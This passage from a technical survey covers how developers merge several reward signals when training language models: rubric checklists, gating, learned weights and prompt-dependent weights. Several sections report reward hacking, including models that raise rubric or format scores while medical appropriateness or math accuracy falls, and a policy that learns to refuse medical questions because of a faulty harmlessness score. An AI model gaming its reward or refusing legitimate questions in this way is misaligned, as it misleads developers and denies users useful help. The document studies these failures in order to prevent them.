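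Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe a fixed threshold as more principled and scalable than a prompt-dependent reference. In Wang and colleagues' ablation, however, transforming rewards with a fixed reference of zero worked worse than not transforming them. The two experiments transformed different dimensions and used differently shaped transformations, so they don't show which choice is better. The prompt-dependent constants in the rewards remain a theoretical objection to a fixed threshold.

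### Checklists that let easy criteria pay for critical ones

By 2026 many developers were training on rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model checks one at a time. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response satisfies. When each prompt has dozens of criteria, the model being trained can easily exploit this reward by satisfying some criteria to make up for failing others.

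*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures the damage in medical advice by training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and evaluating it in two ways. Coverage is the share of detailed criteria that the answers meet, which is the kind of score that training maximises. Appropriateness uses separate criteria, written by physicians and never used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for the case.

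A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water can earn the same reward, although the reminder is much easier to produce. The researchers checked this before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how many points the reward changed under three schemes: the usual sum, a scheme that groups the same criteria and rewards a group only if the answer meets all of them, and ProRubric, their own method.

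| Edit | Separate criteria | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

When item scores are simply added up, as is usual, an answer that omits the key advice but mentions one more item scores higher. ProRubric rewrites each group of items as a single description and adds a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's credit if it applies.

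Grouping changes how much each criterion adds to the expected reward. If a response meets each criterion independently of the others, meeting one raises the expected reward by the group's weight times the probability that the response meets all the others. In a group of three, that increase is a quarter of the group's weight when the other two each have a probability of 0.5, and the full weight when the response is certain to meet both.

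After training, the results were as follows.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

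Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Making the answers 42% shorter or changing the weights recovered almost none of it. This is good evidence that the merging rule caused much of the loss. But partial credit worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the improvement does not seem to come from strictness itself. None of the better rewards give separate credit for each criterion.

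None of the rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. ProRubric still adds up its groups, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. Fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset reached 66.3, well above every reinforcement-learning method. Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so the wording of the criteria also mattered.

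Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem with only three rewards. They trained models to solve math problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. A short, well-formatted wrong answer earns 2 points, while a correct answer that fails on both format and length earns 1. Within five training steps, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

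Weighting the accuracy, format and length rewards equally lowered Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on three benchmarks from 55.9% to 37.5%. Yuan and colleagues raised accuracy to 60.7% by increasing the weights of rewards that were low, unstable or no longer improving. They describe the failure of equal weights as a trap that keeps the model from reaching a better balance. However, the average of accuracy, format and length was higher with equal weights (75.4) than with their method (66.8). The equal-weight model therefore did better on the objective it was trained on, which counts formatting as much as a correct answer.

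A gate expresses the priority more directly, as in the earlier experiment that rewarded short answers only when they were correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to questions about images. The reward is zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more of them. Otherwise it is the weighted sum. On three training sets, the method scored between 0.8 and 1.7 points higher than training on final answers alone, averaged over 15 benchmarks. The method also changed how the criteria were scored, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

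Developers can also choose how much of the reward a failure cancels. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which also trains models on images, one confirmed pitfall removes the credit for both the final answer and every positive criterion. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, violating a strict criterion gives a penalty score only to that criterion's dimension. The reward is a weighted sum of the dimension scores, so a good score on one dimension can still offset the penalty on another.

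### What strict rules cost

If a response must pass every criterion to earn any reward, one wrong judgment can remove the whole reward. Suppose a response meets ten essential criteria and the judge wrongly fails each one 5% of the time, independently. The response gets its reward with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, and gets nothing the other 40% of the time. In a weighted sum with equal weights, one such error would reduce the reward by a tenth.

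Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, show that this can outweigh the benefit. They mark which criteria depend on others: credit for using evidence well, for example, should depend on the facts being right. A hard gate removes the credit for a criterion when the response fails the one it depends on. Their softer method, GEAR, scales the credit down:

credit = p × (q + (1 − q)λ).

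Here p is the judge's probability that the response meets the criterion, q is the probability that it meets the prerequisite criterion, and λ is the share of credit the response keeps if it fails the prerequisite. With p = 0.9, q = 0.3 and λ = 0.2, the credit is 0.40, compared with 0.9 under a plain sum and 0 under a hard gate.

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each rule and averaged the scores on medical, writing and legal tasks. Hard gating scored 64.0, the plain sum 66.4 and GEAR 72.6. The order was the same with Llama-3.1-8B and in a second evaluation with different judges. In 300 human-labelled cases, GEAR preserved 65% of the credit that responses deserved, while hard gating preserved only 23%. But the dependencies have to be right. When they connected the criteria at random, GEAR did slightly worse than the plain sum on the medical benchmark.

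Strict rules can also leave the training algorithm with little signal. GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when all the answers to it receive the same reward. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put every criterion into one group, this happened in about two thirds of its sets of answers. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured a related loss from rounding the judge's verdicts. Merged scores based on the judge's log-odds correctly ranked a whole set of answers by the number of criteria each satisfied 75.3% of the time. Rounding each verdict to yes or no reduced this to 31.4%, largely because of ties.

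The log-sigmoid reward is smooth, so it avoids ties, but one faulty dimension can still distort it. Suppose a harmlessness model wrongly scores a sound medical answer 4 points below the reference, and the answer is 3 points above the reference on helpfulness. A refusal that is 3 points below the reference on helpfulness and level with it on harmlessness would then get a higher total reward than the answer.

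| Response | Sum | Log-sigmoid sum |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answer | −1 | −4.07 |
| Refusal | −3 | −3.74 |

The sum ranks the medical answer higher, while the log-sigmoid reward, the minimum and the partial Inada reward all rank the refusal higher. If the harmlessness model makes this error throughout medicine, the policy will learn to refuse medical questions, and making its answers more helpful cannot prevent this. Training also puts the most pressure on the dimension with the lowest scores, so a model that wrongly scores responses too low has the most influence where it is wrong.

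Limiting how much any one dimension can subtract would reduce this risk. Fan and colleagues do this for rubrics by clipping every criterion's score to a range between a typical low and a typical high score, both estimated from the current set of answers. This ranked answers more accurately than the other methods they compared. They also tried equalising the criteria's influence using the true labels, but that lowered the share of correctly ranked sets from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because it amplified the noise in criteria that the judge could barely distinguish.

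Clipping also limits the penalty when a low score is accurate. If no dimension can subtract more than 3 points, a faulty harmlessness model can do only limited damage, but an extremely harmful response loses no more than a moderately harmful one. The right limit depends on whether errors in the reward model or the responses it is meant to catch pose the greater risk to the developer.

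## Learning the weights from overall judgements

A developer can estimate the weights if people have also judged which of two responses is better overall. The developer scores both responses on every dimension, computes the difference in scores on each, and finds the weights that best predict the overall judgements.

### Logistic regression on score gaps

For a comparison in which a rater preferred y⁺ to y⁻, write the gap on dimension i as

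dᵢ = rᵢ(x,y⁺) − rᵢ(x,y⁻).

The merged score gives this choice a probability of σ(Σ wᵢdᵢ). The loss, summed over all comparisons, is

L(w) = −Σ log σ(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ).

This is logistic regression with score gaps as inputs, which economists call a binary logit (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). Its loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss for an ordinary reward model, but the dimensions' reward models stay fixed and only the n weights change. The loss is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The regression has no intercept, because an intercept would favour whichever response came first.

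In the running example, suppose raters' overall judgements favour A over B 73.1% of the time and B over C 98.2% of the time, which are log-odds of 1 and 4. A and B differ only on helpfulness, by 4 points, so the helpfulness weight is 1/4 = 0.25. B and C differ only on harmlessness, also by 4 points, so the harmlessness weight is 4/4 = 1.

| Pair | Gaps (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Raters | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.25 and 1 |
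|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4, 0 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| B over C | 0, 4 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 98.2% |

The fitted weights lower the average loss from 0.41 to 0.34. They also change the ranking of other responses. A response that scores 4 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness ties with B under equal weights, but B beats it 95% of the time under the fitted weights. The fitted weights sum to 1.25 because their total reflects how decisive the raters are.

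When several raters judge the same pair, the developer can use the share who chose each response. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), which infers a language model's preferences from its choices, describes a simple way to do this with standard software. Each pair becomes two rows with the same gaps, one labelled as a win and the other as a loss. If 73% of raters chose the first response, the win row gets a sample weight of 0.73 and the loss row gets 0.27. The method also adds an L2 penalty, which grows with the squares of the learned dimension weights and keeps them from becoming extreme when data are scarce.

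The regression should use comparisons that were not in the reward models' training data. A model that has memorised its training labels predicts them almost perfectly, so the regression would give it too much weight.

### When the dimensions rarely conflict

Suppose the data contain only comparisons like A against C, where the better response leads by 4 on both dimensions. If raters prefer A 98.2% of the time, the regression determines only that the two weights sum to 1. Weights of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) fit equally well, but they give very different predictions when a helpful but harmful response is compared with an unhelpful but harmless one. An L2 penalty selects (0.5, 0.5) because equal weights have the smallest sum of squares. A developer could easily mistake the equal weights for evidence that people value the dimensions equally.

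Real data are rarely this extreme, but correlation still makes the weights imprecise. If two standardised gaps have correlation ρ, the variance of each fitted weight grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.9, the developer needs about five times as many comparisons for the same precision. If the gaps are also normally distributed, the two dimensions favour different responses in only 14% of comparisons, compared with 50% when they are uncorrelated.

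A dimension that seldom varies causes a similar problem. If 1% of 10,000 comparisons involve a harmful response, only about 100 of them help estimate the harmlessness weight, and an L2 penalty pulls that weight towards zero. The weight would be least reliable for the dimension where mistakes may do the most damage.

*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) shows that weights are hard to recover even in a controlled setting. It simulated users with known weights on five dimensions and fitted weights to a limited number of their comparisons. For one user who cared mostly about a few dimensions, the cosine similarity between true and fitted weights was 0.990. For a user with equal weights it was 0.869, which is lower than the 0.894 that would result from ignoring one dimension entirely and weighting the other four equally.

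Collecting better comparisons helps more than collecting more of the same kind. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) chooses pairs that differ on at most two features, hypothesizing that people judge such pairs more reliably. When it assumes error-free answers, it asks about a pair only if two sets of weights that fit all earlier answers give different winners. Suppose the answers so far allow harmlessness to be worth anywhere from one to eight times as much as helpfulness. If one response scores 4 higher on helpfulness and 1 lower on harmlessness, the comparison is informative because the winner depends on whether harmlessness is worth more than four times as much as helpfulness. If one response scores higher on both dimensions, it wins under all of these weights, so the comparison adds no information.

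### Compositional preference models

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, built a whole reward model this way. They asked a language model to score each response on 13 features, such as factuality, readability and whether it gave enough detail, and added the response's length as a 14th. They standardised the scores and fitted the 14 coefficients by regularised logistic regression. For training data, they sampled 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, one from Anthropic and one from online forums (SHP).

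The reward models were compared on sets of 16 answers per prompt, generated with Flan-T5. Claude 2 judged whether the answer each reward model scored highest was better than one chosen at random from the same set.

| Reward model | Win rate, Anthropic data | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|
| 14 coefficients, features from GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| 14 coefficients, features from Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% | 58.0% |
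| Ordinary reward model on Flan-T5-XL | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The last two rows use the same underlying model. The gain is large on the Anthropic data, but on SHP it is well within the standard errors of about 4 points. The method also needed little data, since it has only 14 coefficients to fit. Two models trained on separate samples gave consistent scores once each sample exceeded about 500 comparisons, while ordinary reward models still disagreed at that size.

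The coefficients were less stable across the models that scored the features. With GPT-3.5, the largest coefficient on the Anthropic data was for helpfulness, at 0.246. With Flan-T5, the largest was for whether the response failed to consider the context, at 0.420, and helpfulness was not in the top three. The raters' choices were the same in both cases, so the coefficients depend on more than what raters value. They also depend on how well the scorer measures each feature and how much the features overlap.

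Learning the weights still requires choosing the features. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) generates them automatically and reports that they perform about as well as Go and colleagues' features when it uses the same number, and better when it uses more.

### ENCORE and noisy criteria

Suppose people care equally about two unrelated dimensions, but half the variance in the reward model's scores for one of them is random error. The regression gives that dimension about half the weight of the other, because a one-point lead in its score corresponds on average to a true lead of half a point. This is sensible for prediction, but a dimension people care about a great deal may get a low weight because its reward model measures it poorly.

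In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduce the weight of unreliable criteria without fitting weights. They had Llama 3 70B rate responses from 0 to 1 on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. They measured the entropy of each rule's ratings, which is high when ratings are spread evenly over many values and zero when they are all the same. Ratings on rules with higher entropy were less accurate at predicting which response people preferred, with a correlation of −0.93 between entropy and accuracy on 70,000 pairs from two datasets combined. An earlier, extended version, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (2025), reported a correlation of −0.89 with twenty rules and a smaller rating model.

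ENCORE sets each weight from the entropy Hᵢ of rule i's ratings:

wᵢ = exp(−Hᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(−Hⱼ/τ).

The default τ is 2. If ratings come in steps of 0.1, entropy ranges from 0 to log 11, or about 2.4, so the most trusted rule can have at most 3.3 times the weight of the least trusted one.

The theoretical argument is that logistic regression would keep an uninformative rule's weight near zero if the weight started at zero. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight wᵢ is a sum over comparisons. Each term is the rule's rating gap multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1 that depends on the merged prediction. If the rule rates preferred responses no higher on average than rejected ones, the positive and negative terms cancel, so the slope stays near zero and the weight barely changes.

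This argument is sound for uninformative rules, but Li and colleagues equate them with high-entropy rules. A rule that rates every preferred response 1 and every rejected response 0 predicts preferences perfectly, yet it has the highest possible entropy for two values. A rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, although it contributes nothing to any comparison. In the extended version, they respond that a capable model would rarely give constant ratings. The case for ENCORE therefore depends on the measured correlation, which developers should check on their own criteria.

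Li and colleagues tested ENCORE on the safety tasks of RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. With a Llama 3.1 8B reward model, accuracy was 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights set by a neural network. Most of the gain came from one task, Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. No other task improved by more than 2 points over equal weights. On a second base model, ENCORE reached 83.1% and equal weights 77.7%, but random weights reached 80.6%, so one simple weighting can beat another by almost 3 points without any principle behind it.

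### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights are a poor fit when criteria matter on some prompts and not on others. Harmlessness should count heavily for a question about poisons and hardly at all for a question about algebra. The developer can make the weights a function of the prompt:

R(x,y) = Σ wᵢ(x) rᵢ(x,y).

The result still fits Bradley-Terry exactly, because every response gets one score, and the unknown prompt constants cancel as they do with fixed weights.

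Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, use this design in ArmoRM. They trained it in two stages:

1. They added a linear layer to a frozen Llama 3 8B reward model and trained it to predict ratings on 19 dimensions from eight datasets.
2. They froze that layer too and trained a small gating network, which reads the model's internal representation of the prompt and outputs non-negative weights that sum to one. Its training used overall comparisons from ten datasets and the Bradley-Terry loss, with one extra parameter for the scale of the scores.

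Most of the dimensions' scores rose with verbosity, and non-negative weights cannot subtract that shared tendency. Before weighting, Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore replaced each score with

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity,

choosing λᵢ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. For example, with λ = 0.5, a response with 3.5 for helpfulness and 4 for verbosity drops to 1.5. One with 3 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity drops to 2 and now ranks higher. The correction removes any real benefit of length along with the bias. If longer answers in the reference data were better because they contained necessary information, the corrected score no longer credits them for it.

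ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its frozen layers. It improved most on reasoning (97.3 vs. 86.4) and difficult chat comparisons (76.8 vs. 65.1), and scored slightly lower on easy chat. The published comparison doesn't include a version with fixed weights, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the gating network and how much from the additional ratings. In Li and colleagues' safety experiment, a similar network beat equal weights by only half a point.

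These RewardBench scores are now mainly of historical interest. By October 2024 several models had scored above 90, which left little room to tell good methods apart, and RewardBench 2 followed in 2025.

*VRM* (2026) also infers weights from the prompt, but uses the ratings of the preferred response to guide them. It standardises those ratings and converts them into target weights, so a dimension gets a larger target if the preferred response scored higher on it. This confuses how well the response did on a dimension with how important that dimension was. If raters chose an answer because it was accurate, and it was also extremely polite, the target would give politeness a large weight.

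### Weights that depend on the response

Weights can differ between two responses to the same prompt. As long as the weights for a response depend only on the prompt and that response, the formula gives it one score, so a single reward model can still represent the merged probabilities. However, the prompt constants are multiplied by different weights for each response, so they no longer cancel when the two are compared. The scores on each dimension therefore need a meaningful zero, as absolute ratings have.

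Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, use such weights to give more influence to a response's weaker dimensions. They convert ratings on 15 dimensions, from accuracy to creativity, to a range from 0 to 1 and set

wᵢ(x,y) = exp(1 − rᵢ) / Σ exp(1 − rⱼ).

With two dimensions, a response that scores 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other gets weights of 0.31 and 0.69, so its reward is 0.35. A response that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.50. This limits how much a high score can make up for a low one, but less strictly than the minimum rule does.

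Keeping scores between 0 and 1 ensures that improving a dimension always raises the reward. If scores can exceed this range, an improvement can lower the reward, because the improved dimension loses weight faster than its score rises. For example, a response with scores of 0 and 1 would get a reward of 0.27, but one with scores of 0 and 4 would get only 0.07.

STAGE's main idea is to introduce the dimensions gradually. A short trial run with all 15 dimensions first identifies the hardest ones, meaning those whose scores improve slowly or fluctuate. Training then starts with the hardest dimension and adds the others one at a time, keeping all earlier ones in the reward. STAGE adds the next dimension when every current score is close to its best value for that stage, both on the latest batch and over a recent window, or when the stage reaches its maximum length. It sets the weights to help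 weak dimensions and uses no overall judgements, so the weights are not an estimate of what people prefer.

On Qwen3-0.6B, STAGE averaged 44.8 over 16 benchmark columns, compared with 39.3 for training on all the dimensions at once and 32.8 for the untrained model. On Llama 3 8B, the averages were 62.9, 57.6 and 52.4. Two columns from OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals, account for most of STAGE's advantage over training on all the dimensions at once. On Qwen3-0.6B, STAGE scored 89.0 and 63.9 on these columns, while the simpler method scored 54.3 and 5.5. Over the other 14 columns, STAGE averaged 40.3 and the simpler method 40.7. On Llama, STAGE led by about one point over those 14 columns.

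The adaptive weights contributed less than the schedule. With these weights but without the stability tests or the difficulty order, the Qwen model averaged 38.1, slightly below ordinary training on all dimensions. Adding the tests raised this to 42.2, and adding the order raised it to 44.8. Tong and colleagues note that each result comes from a single run with automatic judges.

### Weights that depend on the pair

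People may also weigh the criteria differently for each comparison. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) assumes this explicitly, with weights that depend on the prompt and both responses. The merged log-odds become

logit P(a over b) = Σ wᵢ(x,a,b) (rᵢ(a) − rᵢ(b)),

and they may no longer add along a chain.

Suppose raters divide their attention equally among the dimensions on which two responses differ. A and B differ only in helpfulness, so helpfulness gets all the weight and the log-odds are 4. B and C differ only in harmlessness, and the log-odds are also 4. A and C differ in both, so each dimension gets half the weight and the log-odds are 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they would have to be 8, the sum of the first two. No score can therefore reproduce these choices, even though the raters behave sensibly on each pair.

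*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies how such effects arise when some differences are harder to notice than others. In its model, the log-odds that a rater prefers one response to another equal the true difference in reward times the attention the pair gets, plus a term for habits such as favouring the first response. Attention only rescales the scores if it is the same for every pair, but if it varies, the fitted ranking can be wrong even when most raters choose correctly on every pair.

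In Xing's example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The advantages of the best response are subtle, while the flaws of the worst are obvious next to the middle one. At one setting, the best response beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the middle one beats the worst 88% of the time. If all pairs are equally common, the middle response has the higher average win rate, 64% against 60%, so a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks it first. More labels of the same kind would not correct this. Xing also finds that votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, contain cyclic inconsistencies larger than sampling noise would explain.

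### Training on ratings and comparisons together

A developer can train one model on both ratings and overall comparisons, instead of fitting weights to finished dimension scores. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both for the same responses. Annotators rated each response on five attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, then said which response was better overall and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. After removing pairs on which annotators disagreed too much, the researchers had 7,118 comparisons.

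The overall preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons contain distinctions that a five-point scale misses.

The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B on each kind of data and on both.

| Training data and loss | RewardBench |
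|---|---|
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, loss scaled by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then scaled comparisons | 93.7 |

Training on ratings alone worked about as well as training on comparisons alone, and using them in sequence worked slightly better. Extrapolating the change in the model's parameters from the first stage to the second raised the score to 94.1, the highest on the leaderboard on 1 October 2024. Predicting all five attributes did not improve accuracy, and predicting only helpfulness avoided the need for weights.

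The scaled loss multiplies each comparison's loss by 1, 2 or 3, with larger multipliers for stronger preferences. Suppose raters compare two styles in ten similar pairs, slightly preferring the first in six pairs and strongly preferring the second in the other four. The ordinary loss fits a 60% probability that raters prefer the first style, while the scaled loss fits 6/(6 + 4 × 3), or 33%. The scaled score reflects how strongly raters prefer each style as well as how often they choose it, so it no longer accurately predicts their choices.

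Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train on both kinds of data at the same time. Their model, SMORM, has a shared language model with two output layers, or heads. One head gives a single Bradley-Terry score r, and the other predicts a rating on each dimension. The training loss is the sum of two averages:

loss = average of −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) + average of Σ (predicted ratingᵢ − actual ratingᵢ)².

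The comparisons and the ratings can come from different datasets. As the reward, the developer can use the first head's score alone, the mean of the predicted ratings, or the average of the two. With the first head alone, the dimensions influence the reward only through the shared features, so there are no weights to inspect or adjust.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the mean predicted rating m satisfies

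m(x,y) ≥ c r(x,y) − ε

for constants c and ε. They infer that a response with a high overall score must also have decent ratings. The theorem assumes that ratings and overall preferences are positively related, and it bounds only the mean, so a response can still be very poor on one dimension. If ε is large, the bound says almost nothing.

The main experiment tested whether the reward remains reliable on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers trained Gemma 2B reward models on 80,000 comparisons from one collection and on HelpSteer2 ratings, then trained and tested policies on prompts from a second collection. They optimised against each reward with PPO and best-of-N sampling, which used up to 405 answers per prompt, and judged quality with a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the second collection.

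With SMORM, quality by this standard rose steadily under both PPO and best-of-N sampling, whether they used the first head alone or both heads. GRM, an earlier method that regularises a single-score reward model, improved quality under PPO but lowered it in best-of-N sampling. ODIN, which separates quality from length, improved quality in best-of-N sampling but lowered it under PPO. Training the two heads as separate models and averaging their scores also gave steady gains, but it did worse than an ordinary reward model in best-of-N sampling because the separate rating model was weak. With a Mistral 7B base model, the ordinary reward model and GRM no longer showed clear reward hacking, but SMORM still did better. The standard of quality was itself a reward model, so these results do not show that people preferred the answers.

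Joint training also improved accuracy on fixed comparisons. With Gemma 2B and 40,000 comparisons, SMORM's first head scored 71.0 on RewardBench, while an ordinary reward model scored 64.2. With Mistral 7B, the mean of the predicted ratings scored 79.9, compared with 66.0 when the model was trained on ratings alone. An 8B version with a gating network like ArmoRM's matched ArmoRM's score of 90.4 on the four main categories, using 20,000 rated responses instead of ArmoRM's 585,000.

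*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) also trains one model on ratings and comparisons. It marks which dimensions each dataset covers and leaves the missing ones out of the rating loss, so a developer can combine datasets that rate different qualities.

### Annotators' habits and weights set by policy

Weights fitted to overall judgements also reflect the annotators' habits. If raters tend to pick longer answers because they look thorough, the regression will give positive weight to length, or to dimensions correlated with it. Suppose raters give detail and length a weight of 0.5 each, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. If the regression leaves out length, the fitted weight on detail rises to about 0.9, because more detailed answers also tend to be longer. In Go and colleagues' models, having enough detail had the second-largest coefficient with both feature scorers, and part of that coefficient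 could reflect a preference for long answers.

One remedy is to include length in the regression and then drop its term from the reward. The other weights then describe what raters prefer between answers of equal length. Unlike ArmoRM's correction, this leaves the dimension scores unchanged, so a longer answer still gets credit for being more helpful. The remedy works only for features the developer has thought to measure.

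Developers cannot detect the remaining habits by checking how well the model fits. Xing shows that a consistent habit, such as a fixed bonus for a familiar format, satisfies Bradley-Terry perfectly. If one response is truly better by 1 but raters give the other a bonus of 1.5 for its format, they choose the worse response 62% of the time, and the reward model learns this as a preference. To separate the habit from the value, developers need evidence beyond these comparisons, such as judgements from raters who have more time, or pairs that differ only in format.

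Some apparent habits may also be reasonable preferences. After reinforcement learning against the best HelpSteer2-Preference reward model, one policy's answers were 27% longer than the original model's. Its length-adjusted AlpacaEval score still rose from 38.1 to 57.6. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers and may have its own habits, but the result suggests that the extra text was not just padding.

Even a perfect estimate of how much raters value harmlessness may be the wrong weight for it. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions, or a rater who imagines being that person, does not suffer the harm done to others. The regression also averages the preferences of whoever happened to supply the labels. Developers therefore have good reason to set some weights by policy, as rubric writers already do, and to openly take responsibility for them.

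When a developer combines the two approaches, it is safer to fit all the weights first, on data in which the dimensions conflict, and then raise the harmlessness weight while leaving the others alone. The merged score will then depart from the raters' choices by a known amount, and only on the dimension the developer meant to change. Fixing the harmlessness weight first can distort the other weights. Suppose the raters' true weights are 0.25 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and the data contain only pairs like A and C, where both gaps are 4. If the developer fixes harmlessness at 2 and then fits helpfulness, the two weights must still total 1.25 to match the raters' judgements, so the regression sets the helpfulness weight to −0.75, which gives more helpful answers lower scores.

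## Testing a merged reward before and during training

Errors in a merged reward can come from the merging rule, the weights or the reward models for the separate dimensions. A developer can find many of these errors with a few hundred human judgements before reinforcement learning begins. Others appear only when a policy starts to optimise the reward.

### Additivity on held-out triples

The developer runs the additivity test first because it shows whether the merged signal can be a reward. For each of a set of held-out prompts, the developer samples three responses, A, B and C, and computes the merged log-odds for all three pairs. The log-odds of A over C should equal the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C. If they differ by more than rounding error, no reward model that gives each response a single score can reproduce the merged probabilities.

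The same test on people's overall choices shows whether any score could be faithful to them. Human choices are noisy, but one judgement per pair is enough if there are many triples. Under Bradley-Terry, the cycle "a beats b, b beats c, c beats a" should appear as often as its reverse. The developer labels the responses a, b and c in order of merged score, gives each pair to a different rater, and counts the two kinds of cycle. A lopsided count is a failure. (A single rater who judged all three pairs would tend to be consistent, which would hide conflicts between raters.)

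If people's choices follow the linear pool in the running example, the cycle that starts with A beating B has a probability of 0.741 × 0.741 × 0.018 = 0.010, and its reverse has a probability of 0.259 × 0.259 × 0.982 = 0.066. A test at the 5% level needs about 12 cycles to have an 80% chance of detecting this imbalance. Observing that many cycles takes roughly 160 triples, or 480 judgements.

A balanced count is weaker evidence because violations in opposite directions cancel out. The imbalance reverses when the responses in a triple differ on only one of two linearly pooled dimensions, so the developer should count these triples separately from those in which different pairs differ on different dimensions.

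### Merged probabilities and people's overall choices

Next, the developer groups held-out pairs by the merged reward's predicted probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring response, then checks how often they do. If the predicted probability is 88% but people choose that response 73% of the time, the score gaps are about twice as large as they should be. If the same factor corrects every group, changing the temperature is enough. If the predictions are accurate when responses differ in helpfulness but not when they differ in harmlessness, the weights or the merging rule need to change.

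The number of judgements depends on how far apart the competing predictions are. In the running example, the average of the scores predicts that people choose A over B 88.1% of the time, and linear pooling predicts 74.1%. To reject a predicted rate p₀ when the true rate is p₁, with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the developer needs about

n = (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)².

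With p₀ = 0.741 and p₁ = 0.881, the required number of judgements is (0.859 + 0.272)² / 0.140², or about 65. Rejecting the average when linear pooling is correct takes about 52.

The judgements must be independent. If each rater judges five similar pairs and a rater's answers have a correlation of 0.2, the developer needs 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many judgements, or about 118.

This calculation also assumes that the score scale is known. If it isn't, the result for A and B may not distinguish the two rules. If people choose A 74% of the time, linear pooling fits, but so does averaging the scores after dividing each one by 1.9. An observed rate of 88% would rule out equal-weight linear pooling, which cannot exceed 75% for this pair at any scale.

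When the rate is 74%, the developer must also compare A with C. With the scores rescaled to fit the other two pairs, their average predicts that A beats C 89.1% of the time, while linear pooling predicts 98.2%. A likelihood-ratio test of additivity needs about 100 judgements on each of the three pairs to detect this difference. The total of about 300 is fewer than the 480 single judgements, but the test covers only one triple.

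### Accuracy where the dimensions conflict

Pairs in which one response is better on every dimension can be used to test the separate reward models, but not the weights that combine them. The developer should therefore report accuracy separately for pairs on which the dimensions disagree.

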